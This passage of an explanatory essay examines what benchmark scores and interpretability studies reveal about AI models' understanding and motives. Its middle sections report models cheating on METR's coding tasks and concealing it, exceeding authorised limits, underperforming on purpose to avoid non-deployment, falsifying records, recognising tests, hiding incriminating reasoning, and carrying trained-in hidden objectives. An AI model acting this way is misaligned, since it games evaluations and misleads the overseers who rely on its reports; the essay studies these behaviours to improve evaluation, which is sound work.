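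Some features of the study may not carry over to other models. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't easily work digit by digit, and a model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to column addition. The researchers also chose the types of rule from patterns a person could recognise. And the model had to answer at once, whereas current models can write out steps or run a program.

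In March 2025, Anthropic reported a related method in one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.) traces how the model calculates 36 + 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing in the traced computation matches this. The model had been trained on many descriptions of how people add and had no obvious way to observe its own calculation, so the explanation wasn't necessarily an attempt to deceive. But a model asked for its method can describe a correct way to add that isn't the one it used.

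Anthropic's researchers traced the steps in a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method, explains that they built it by swapping the original model's blocks of neurons for more interpretable components trained to imitate them. The imitation is only approximate, so a path in the replacement is a hypothesis about the original model, and it needs interventions on the original to support it.

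### Board positions, maps and laws

Arithmetic has few plausible procedures, so it is easier to study than what a model has learned about the world its training data comes from. Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs, provides a small world for studying this. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

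A language model trained only on the move sequences of Othello games learned to predict legal moves. It might have memorised which moves tend to follow which, or it might have kept track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity, and the probes were usually right. A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, so they then altered the activity to represent a disc of the other colour on a square. The model switched to predicting moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game, so the model can hardly have memorised the legal moves for them.

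The first probes had to be fairly complicated. Neel Nanda and two colleagues later found that much simpler ones worked if they tested for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. As with modular multiplication, the representation had looked complicated because researchers were describing it in terms the network didn't use.

These experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but they don't show that it computes the board by applying the rules as a person would. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work that found the model predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics, similar to Llama's rules for arithmetic. The two findings are compatible, because such heuristics may together produce a board representation that is good enough for most games.

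In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether such a representation is coherent, using transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted a turn that was possible at that point, and the researchers could read the current location fairly well from the models' internal activity. By the usual standards, the models seemed to have learned the street map.

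Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test that requires no access to the inside of a model. If two routes end at the same junction, the same turns are possible afterwards, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different junctions, the model should distinguish between them. The models often failed. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which crossed over other streets. Some of the models also performed poorly when the researchers forced them to take a detour.

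In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues tested whether a transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on simulated orbits, and it predicted the positions of planets accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. Newton's law explains both positions and forces, so a model that had learned the law should have been able to predict the forces after this small amount of training. But the formula that best described its force predictions was not Newton's, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

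The model may have learned the law even though the extra training failed to bring it out, but this explanation would be more convincing with separate evidence of the law inside the model. These were also small transformers trained on only one kind of data, whereas a large language model's training data includes physics textbooks. The results show that a model can be excellent at next-step prediction without having learned a coherent map or law, but not that this is true of every model that predicts well.

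The taxi study also shows that a probe for the current location can succeed on most routes even if the locations don't fit together into a possible city. Checking whether they do requires comparing the model's behaviour across many routes. Li and colleagues' intervention comes closer to such a check than a probe does, because it tests what follows from a changed board, but they too could test only a sample of positions.

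### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim et al., 2025) uses ablation to examine what benchmarks measure. If a benchmark measures deductive reasoning, removing the parts a model uses for deductive reasoning should lower the model's score.

They chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and the recall of details from a passage. For each ability they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten specialists who looked at a sample matched the questions to the intended abilities 92% of the time. The team then estimated which weights mattered most for each set of questions, set about 1% of the weights in the neuron blocks to zero, and ran ten well-known benchmarks again. They calculated the impact of losing an ability as

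impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

An impact of 1 means that the model falls to the level of guessing, and 0 means that nothing changes.

Every benchmark depended on more than one ability. The main model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Its performance on LogiQA, which is meant to test logical reasoning, depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning and only modestly on deduction. Its performance on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K depended most on knowledge recall and on understanding how the things in a passage are related, and moderately on quantitative reasoning. If these estimates are right, they are direct evidence that the names of benchmarks are a poor guide to what the scores measure.

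However, the specialists could confirm only that the labels fit the questions, and one result gives a reason to doubt that they also describe the weights. Removing the weights labelled as quantitative reasoning lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. It lowered the score on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. One would expect the loss of quantitative reasoning to do more harm on the mathematics test. Perhaps the weights do something more general than their label suggests, or other parts of the model can take over in mathematics but not in general knowledge.

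To avoid damaging the model more generally, Kim and colleagues removed weights only from the neuron blocks. When they removed weights from the attention components as well, the GSM8K score dropped to around 10% and the model began to write repetitive nonsense. They also found that removing some abilities raised the LogiQA score by one or two percentage points. They suggest that irrelevant knowledge can mislead a model, but changes this small may be due to chance.

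The three models tested, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, had similar but far from identical profiles. A benchmark may therefore draw on different abilities in different models, much as the same sum can exercise different skills in two students. This would make it hard to say what a benchmark measures without specifying the model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when researchers have found a circuit that reproduces a model's answers and have interpreted every part of it, a different explanation might fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

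Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Simple logic can do this in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for the two acceptable cases, first input 1 and second 0, or first input 0 and second 1, and accept either. The two procedures have different intermediate steps but always give the same output.

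Méloux and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and ran every possible circuit in it by itself. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network that carried them out. They tested whether changing a step in the procedure had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons, using an intervention similar to patching. Both procedures passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements. Larger networks had even more explanations.

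This is a serious problem for claims that a model uses one procedure rather than another, because the usual criteria accepted both. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains a circuit very little. Similarly, asking Carl a single multiplication question can't distinguish knowing how to multiply from happening to remember the answer. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to about four, but it did not fall to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

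Some of these circuits may work when they run alone but play little part in the complete network. A stricter criterion would also require that removing the circuit destroys the ability. The five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network meet both criteria, because the network failed without them and needed little else. This is stronger evidence than showing only that a circuit reproduces the answers. However, Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over whether intervening on a model's activity can switch on pathways that are normally dormant. If it can, the intervention would reveal something the model could do but usually doesn't.

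One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different things but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. If engineers can use an explanation of a model to predict and correct its mistakes, it may not matter that another explanation would work too. This attitude is sensible for engineering, but it doesn't help with a claim such as "this model reasons and doesn't merely follow surface cues" unless all the explanations that fit the evidence agree on it.

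### What a circuit is for

Developers don't understand how large models do most of the things they do, as Anthropic conceded in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, its blog post about the 2025 work. The most complete results come from studies of toy networks or models with a few billion weights. Detailed measurements also require access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't repeat them on a leading commercial model unless the developer lets them.

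Even a complete list of a model's circuits would need behavioural tests to interpret it, because the circuits aren't labelled with their functions. Nikankin and colleagues could tell that a neuron responds most strongly to results between 150 and 180 only by giving the model many arithmetic problems and observing when the neuron activated. They found their circuit using only prompts that consisted of two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, and that the model answered correctly. The model may use the same circuit when a subtraction appears in a story about a shopkeeper, or it may handle the story differently. To find out, researchers have to write the story, change its numbers and wording one at a time, and check whether the same neurons still determine the answer.

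## What scores say about a system's motives

Even if researchers could trace every step by which a model repairs a faulty computer program, they might not know what the repair was for. The model may be fixing the fault that the user reported, or writing whatever code will pass the automated checks. It may also do honest work only in situations that resemble a test. On an ordinary benchmark question, each of these motives can lead to the same code and the same score.

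The motives come apart only when circumstances change:

| Motive | Ordinary test | Test with a grader that bad work can fool | Work that seems unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | good work | good work | good work |
| Satisfying the grader | good work | whatever the grader accepts | hard to predict |
| Behaving well when a test seems likely | good work | good work, if the model suspects a test | possibly bad work |

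A high score on an ordinary test is about equally likely whichever motive the system has, so by the law of likelihood it isn't evidence for one motive over another.

### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a simple example. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The program that controls the character learns by reinforcement, meaning that training makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward, which only the coin provides.

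Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a program on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. It learned to finish them competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but used it for something other than what the training was meant to reward. They call this goal misgeneralization.

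No score from the training levels could have revealed it. On those levels, a run that reaches the coin also reaches the right-hand end, and vice versa. For every possible score, therefore,

P(score | aims for the coin) = P(score | aims for the right-hand end)

The ratio stays at 1 whether there are ten levels or ten million. New levels wouldn't help if the coin stayed in the same place, much as BERT's shortcut kept working on new MNLI questions. Training didn't favor either aim, since it rewarded them equally, but running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

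Even with the coin moved, the score alone can mislead. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained program got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That figure is weak evidence that the program wanted the coin, because a baseline program got it in 55.50%. A character that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at staying alive. Watching the trained program play was more informative, because it kept moving to the right after it had passed the coin.

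"Aims for the right-hand end" could mean that the program was heading for the wall there or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A researcher who had looked only at those estimates would have predicted that the program would stop there.

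The remedy was to include training levels on which the two aims earn different rewards. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a program to seek it anywhere. But the designers have to know which feature to vary. The original training levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position.

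In some cases it isn't clear what a program should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A language model that writes software can also pass tests in ways its examiners didn't intend. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

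In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested in its standard harness. By cheating METR means exploiting flaws in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
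|---|---|---|
| count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose a model cheats on a share c of its attempts, always gets away with it, and would solve a share a of the tasks if it worked honestly. If it cheats at random, its score with cheating counted as failure is

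(1 − c)a

and with cheating counted as success it is

(1 − c)a + c

Under the first rule, a model with a = 0.8 and c = 0.5 gets the same score, 40%, as one with a = 0.4 and c = 0. The first model is twice as able and much less trustworthy, but the score shows neither difference. Under the second rule, the models score 90% and 40%, but the first gets credit for cheating. To show both differences, one would have to report a and c separately.

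Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats at random. It probably cheats more often when honest work is failing, in which case the remaining tasks are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. In Sol's case, METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore best understood as what Sol achieved within the rules under those particular instructions. To judge Sol's ability, METR also considered other benchmark scores and the general trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

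The cheating is evidence about motive. A model that aims to pass is much more likely to use a forbidden method that produces a pass than a model that aims to do the task as instructed. Sol may have misunderstood the rules in some attempts, but METR also noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour, which a misunderstanding doesn't explain.

METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could either be behaving better or have learned to avoid detection.

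### Good conduct in a suspected test

OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their authorised limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limits in 48% of cases. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a figure of 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The most obvious explanation is that Astra is better behaved, but it might also have recognised the test. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing. It said that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

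Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for the ability to tell a test from real use. It sometimes appears in the text a model writes before answering. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites two early measurements. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its scheming runs. Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

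OpenAI's model o3 showed a similar rise on tests from a 2025 study with Apollo Research. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report that the share of cases in which o3 wrote that its conduct was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no tests of conduct.

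Remarks of this kind give only a minimum estimate of how often models recognize tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish test prompts from real users' messages using the internal activity of six open models. The probes partly succeeded in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts that the probes rated most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark. A probe shows only that the information is present, but when the researchers altered the activity of four of the models in the direction the probe had found, those models wrote about being tested more often.

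Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them to classify each one. Given a random record of each kind, the probability that a model rated the test as more test-like was between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Some of this may reflect writing style, because the ratings also depended on who had written the replies. These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

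Anthropic's 2026 system cards are less precise but support the same conclusion. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation awareness significantly more than earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, reports signs of suspicion in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview transcripts, based on the model's internal activity.

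We can estimate how much this weakens a good result. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, suspects a share d of tests, and behaves well in a share g of the others. Its chance of passing one test of conduct is

d + (1 − d)g

For illustration, if d = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the chance of passing one test is 0.95, and the chance of passing twenty independent tests is about 0.36. A reliably well-behaved model would be certain to pass all twenty, so the clean record favours it by less than 3 to 1. If the other model never suspected it was being tested, its chance of passing all twenty would be 0.5^20, and the same record would favour the reliable model by about a million to 1.

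Still, recognising a test doesn't have to change what a model does. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 wrote more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. But the earlier study of o3 found that the model's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the internal activity associated with awareness changed behaviour. A model may also behave worse in a test because it takes the consequences to be unreal, so there is no standard correction to apply to the score.

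A model may also have a motive for scoring badly. In another of the tests, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. The finished model deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of cases. The OpenAI researchers also ran a version in which a low score would prevent deployment. They kept the questions and changed only the consequence of the score, much as Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin. During training, o3 increasingly reasoned about being evaluated, but only in the version where a high score would prevent deployment.

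The most ambiguous result comes from a test of whether o3 would falsify records. Misconduct fell from 95.2% late in the model's capability training to 0.7% at release, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's conduct because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

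### Searching for a trained-in objective

To test whether investigators can discover a model's motive, researchers need a model whose motive they already know, which they can create by training. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high reward by exploiting faults in how its answers were graded, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that had not been told the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

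Four teams are too few to show which kinds of access help most, and the game can't be repeated with people who know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russian interests, and had another language model investigate them. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

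| Access given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| chat, plus altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second language model prepared the material for the two most successful methods. Without this help, similar methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them.

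One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator seldom found it by chatting, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. But when the model wrote the user's lines, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to vary the user's employer, and it then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the model.

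Access to the models' internal activity did little to help the investigator. For models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of training to conceal it, access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, it slightly lowered the rate. Trying to make models more honest worked worst, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

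Internal measurements may still be useful for finding motives, despite these results. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model and sometimes misread good clues. When one summary described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, for example, the investigator took this for flattery. A human expert might have done better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours put in by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. The investigator also knew there was something to look for, unlike an auditor of an ordinary model.

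### A model's stated reasons

Asking a model why it did something and reading its chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer) are much easier methods, but both call for caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59, though one example doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, an accurate account of its reasons should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies such tests to 12 reasoning models. It also describes an older method, in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the altered steps.

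*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. The model acknowledged the hint in both its chain of thought and its answer in 32.4% of them, only in its chain of thought in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the influence about two thirds of the time.

This makes the chain of thought look quite useful, but a hint is easy to detect because the researchers planted it and know what words to look for. It is harder to tell whether a chain of thought has left out a wish to please the grader, because nobody has an independent record of that wish. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds mismatches without planted hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different plausible argument each time. Reasoning models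 did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

A model that aims only at the task has little reason to write about how to satisfy a hidden grader, so a passage that does this is strong evidence that the model is aiming at the grader. The absence of such passages is much weaker evidence that it isn't, especially if training has penalised the model for revealing such thoughts. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training on the chain of thought. Even an incriminating passage may not explain an action. The OpenAI researchers who studied o3 could not tell directly from its chain of thought why it had misbehaved.

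The absence of incriminating reasoning in a model's chain of thought may also be getting harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to. But on the test of authorised limits, where Astra scored 0% and Sol scored 48%, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

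### Whether models have motives

All of this assumes that there is a motive to find, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) doubt in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters. A character may convincingly act as if it wanted something, but in their view the system underneath has no beliefs or goals of its own and is "role-play all the way down". On this view, a chatbot that threatens a user is playing a character who makes threats, and its training data contains many such characters.

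A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test without changing its weights, and a different prompt might bring out a character with different aims. If so, a test of the model's conduct measures only one of the characters that users may encounter.

Shanahan and his colleagues accept that the distinction between having a motive and playing a character who has one begins to look "a little moot" once a model can send emails or use other tools. The recipient of a fraudulent email loses the same money whether the model wanted it or was playing someone who did. Other writers have different reasons for doubting that models have motives. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people sometimes attribute to them.

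The main reply is that we can ascribe motives to a system whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) quotes John McCarthy, who in 1979 thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine if this conveyed the same information as it would about a person. Interpretationist philosophers go further and hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way. We can accept the first claim without the second. For example, "The program aims to move right" correctly predicted what the CoinRun character would do at the permeable wall, and we can make that prediction without supposing that the character cared about moving right.

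Without some limit on attributing goals, we could say that a falling apple wants to reach the ground. Langosco and colleagues propose such a limit in a small grid world. They compare a path's probability if it comes from an agent heading for some square with its probability if it comes from a device that follows rules without a goal. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that got stuck after the starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The method can thus recognise a wrong goal as a goal, but they admit that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

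Predicting a language model's behaviour from its motives is also harder than predicting an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it believes there is food on the table. We are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes. If it tells a user something false, it may believe the statement and want to inform the user, or disbelieve it and want to deceive them. The model may do nothing else in the conversation that would show which explanation is right.

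Models' descriptions of their own situation also don't always reflect a clear set of beliefs. The OpenAI researchers found that o3 used words such as "training" and "evaluation" more or less interchangeably, which made it hard to tell whether o3 believed it was being tested.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to language models predicts what they will do in new situations. The same problem affects claims about motives. Saying that Astra aims to stay within its authorised limits implies that it will do so even when a task is tempting and doesn't resemble a test. A result of 0% supports that prediction only to the extent that Astra didn't recognise the test.

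## Proposals for better tests of understanding

A claim about what explains a test score implies predictions about situations nobody has tested yet. Psychologists had to test claims like this about constructs such as anxiety long before AI researchers did. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to do this, and several newer proposals for testing AI build on their idea.

### Cronbach and Meehl's networks

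Suppose a psychologist has written a questionnaire to measure anxiety. Her rough theory is that anxiety rises before an exam, falls after a sedative, makes the heart beat faster, and has little to do with vocabulary. She can therefore predict that scores will rise and fall with anxiety in the first two cases, be higher when the heart beats faster, and be largely unrelated to vocabulary. If these predictions hold, she has reason to think that the questionnaire measures anxiety. If one fails, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong, and she has to revise one of them.

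Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of links between constructs and observations a nomological network. They also warned that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", a point *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) repeats for AI researchers. The same scores can justify one conclusion but not another, so calling a benchmark valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for.

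*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a benchmark without defining the concept first. Social scientists start from a background concept, such as everything people mean by "reasoning", and narrow it down to an explicit definition before they build an instrument and take measurements. Without the definition, it's hard to say which questions belong in the test or what a wrong answer means.

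*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such gaps are, using 29 experts' reviews of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81% |
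| gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53% |
| reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks came with a widely accepted one. The 53% figure is also generous, because it counts benchmarks whose designers only suggested that their questions captured users' intentions better than earlier ones did. Two experts reading the same paper for the review agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

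Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability they want to test, avoid testing other skills, choose representative questions, explain any reuse of old material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, study the errors, and explicitly justify the claim that the score measures that ability. It is easy to choose questions that aren't representative. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles large numbers.

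Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Its designers said the problems probe "informal reasoning" and are difficult because they require reading comprehension as well as logic. Bean and colleagues would measure these two skills separately. They would also let models answer with an expression such as 44 + 58 + 88 and have the scoring program calculate the result, so that a slip in arithmetic doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but that anyone using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning needs to say more about how that performance relates to reasoning.

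### What a claim of reasoning needs

Salaudeen and colleagues match the evidence to the claim. They separate constructs from criteria, which one can measure directly. Accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. They take GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, as their main example. A high score could lead to claims such as these:

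| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer multiple-choice science questions of this kind | the questions cover the subjects properly, and the result holds in other settings |
| The model would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | in addition, GPQA scores predict results in such exams |
| The model can reason scientifically | in addition, the scores fit a theory of reasoning, agree with other tests of reasoning, and don't simply follow unrelated abilities |

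The claim about the qualifying exam doesn't require anyone to know what GPQA measures. If the scores reliably predicted exam results, a university could use them for that purpose even if philosophers never agreed on what reasoning is. Judging a benchmark by what it predicts is sensible for people who buy or regulate AI systems, and it means a benchmark can be useful without telling us much about understanding.

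The claim about reasoning is more demanding. To justify it for deduction, researchers could start with the definition that a system reasons deductively if its conclusions depend on the logical form of the premises and not on their subject. This implies several things that they can check:

- Replacing doctors and actors in a problem with invented creatures should leave the model's answer unchanged.
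- Changing "all" to "some" should change the answer whenever it changes what follows, even though the two versions look almost the same.
- The model should do about as well on logic puzzles in other formats as it does on this test. Psychologists call this convergent validity.
- Its score should not merely reflect how many facts it remembers. This is discriminant validity.

Researchers could also intervene inside the model, since damaging the parts it uses for deduction should hurt its performance most on deductive problems. Benchmark Profiling did not find such a clear pattern for quantitative reasoning.

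Discriminant validity is especially hard to show by comparing models, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading, or correlation with that factor, above 0.76. If the factor is all that two benchmarks have in common, the correlation between them is

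loading of the first × loading of the second

which is at least 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. A reasoning benchmark would therefore correlate substantially with a benchmark for almost anything else.

Correlated scores don't show that all ten benchmarks measure one ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models do better on most tasks, regardless of what the tasks have in common. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models of the same size and generation, or by varying the questions they give to a single model.

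Salaudeen and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out an explicit nomological network for AI. Researchers can check parts of a claim about reasoning, but they have no agreed theory of which parts matter most or what would count as failure.

### Rating questions and models on the same scales

A model's benchmark score depends on the questions as well as on the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to separate the two by rating questions and models on the same 18 scales. The scales include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and working out what other people think. A question gets a rating on each scale, from 0 if it doesn't need that ability to 5 or more.

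OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, using written descriptions of each level with examples. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. This check was necessary because a good definition of an ability doesn't guarantee a test that works. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) argues this point about tests judged by a language model.

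A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an examiner filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

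A simplified example with two abilities shows what a profile adds. Model A has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in knowledge, and model B has 2 in reasoning and 4 in knowledge. Let the chance that a model with ability a meets a demand d be

1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − d)))

which is one half when the two are equal. If a model has to meet both demands to answer correctly, and we treat them as independent, we can multiply the two chances.

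| Demands of the question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning 3, knowledge 1 | 0.88 × 0.88 = 78% | 0.12 × 1.00 = 12% |
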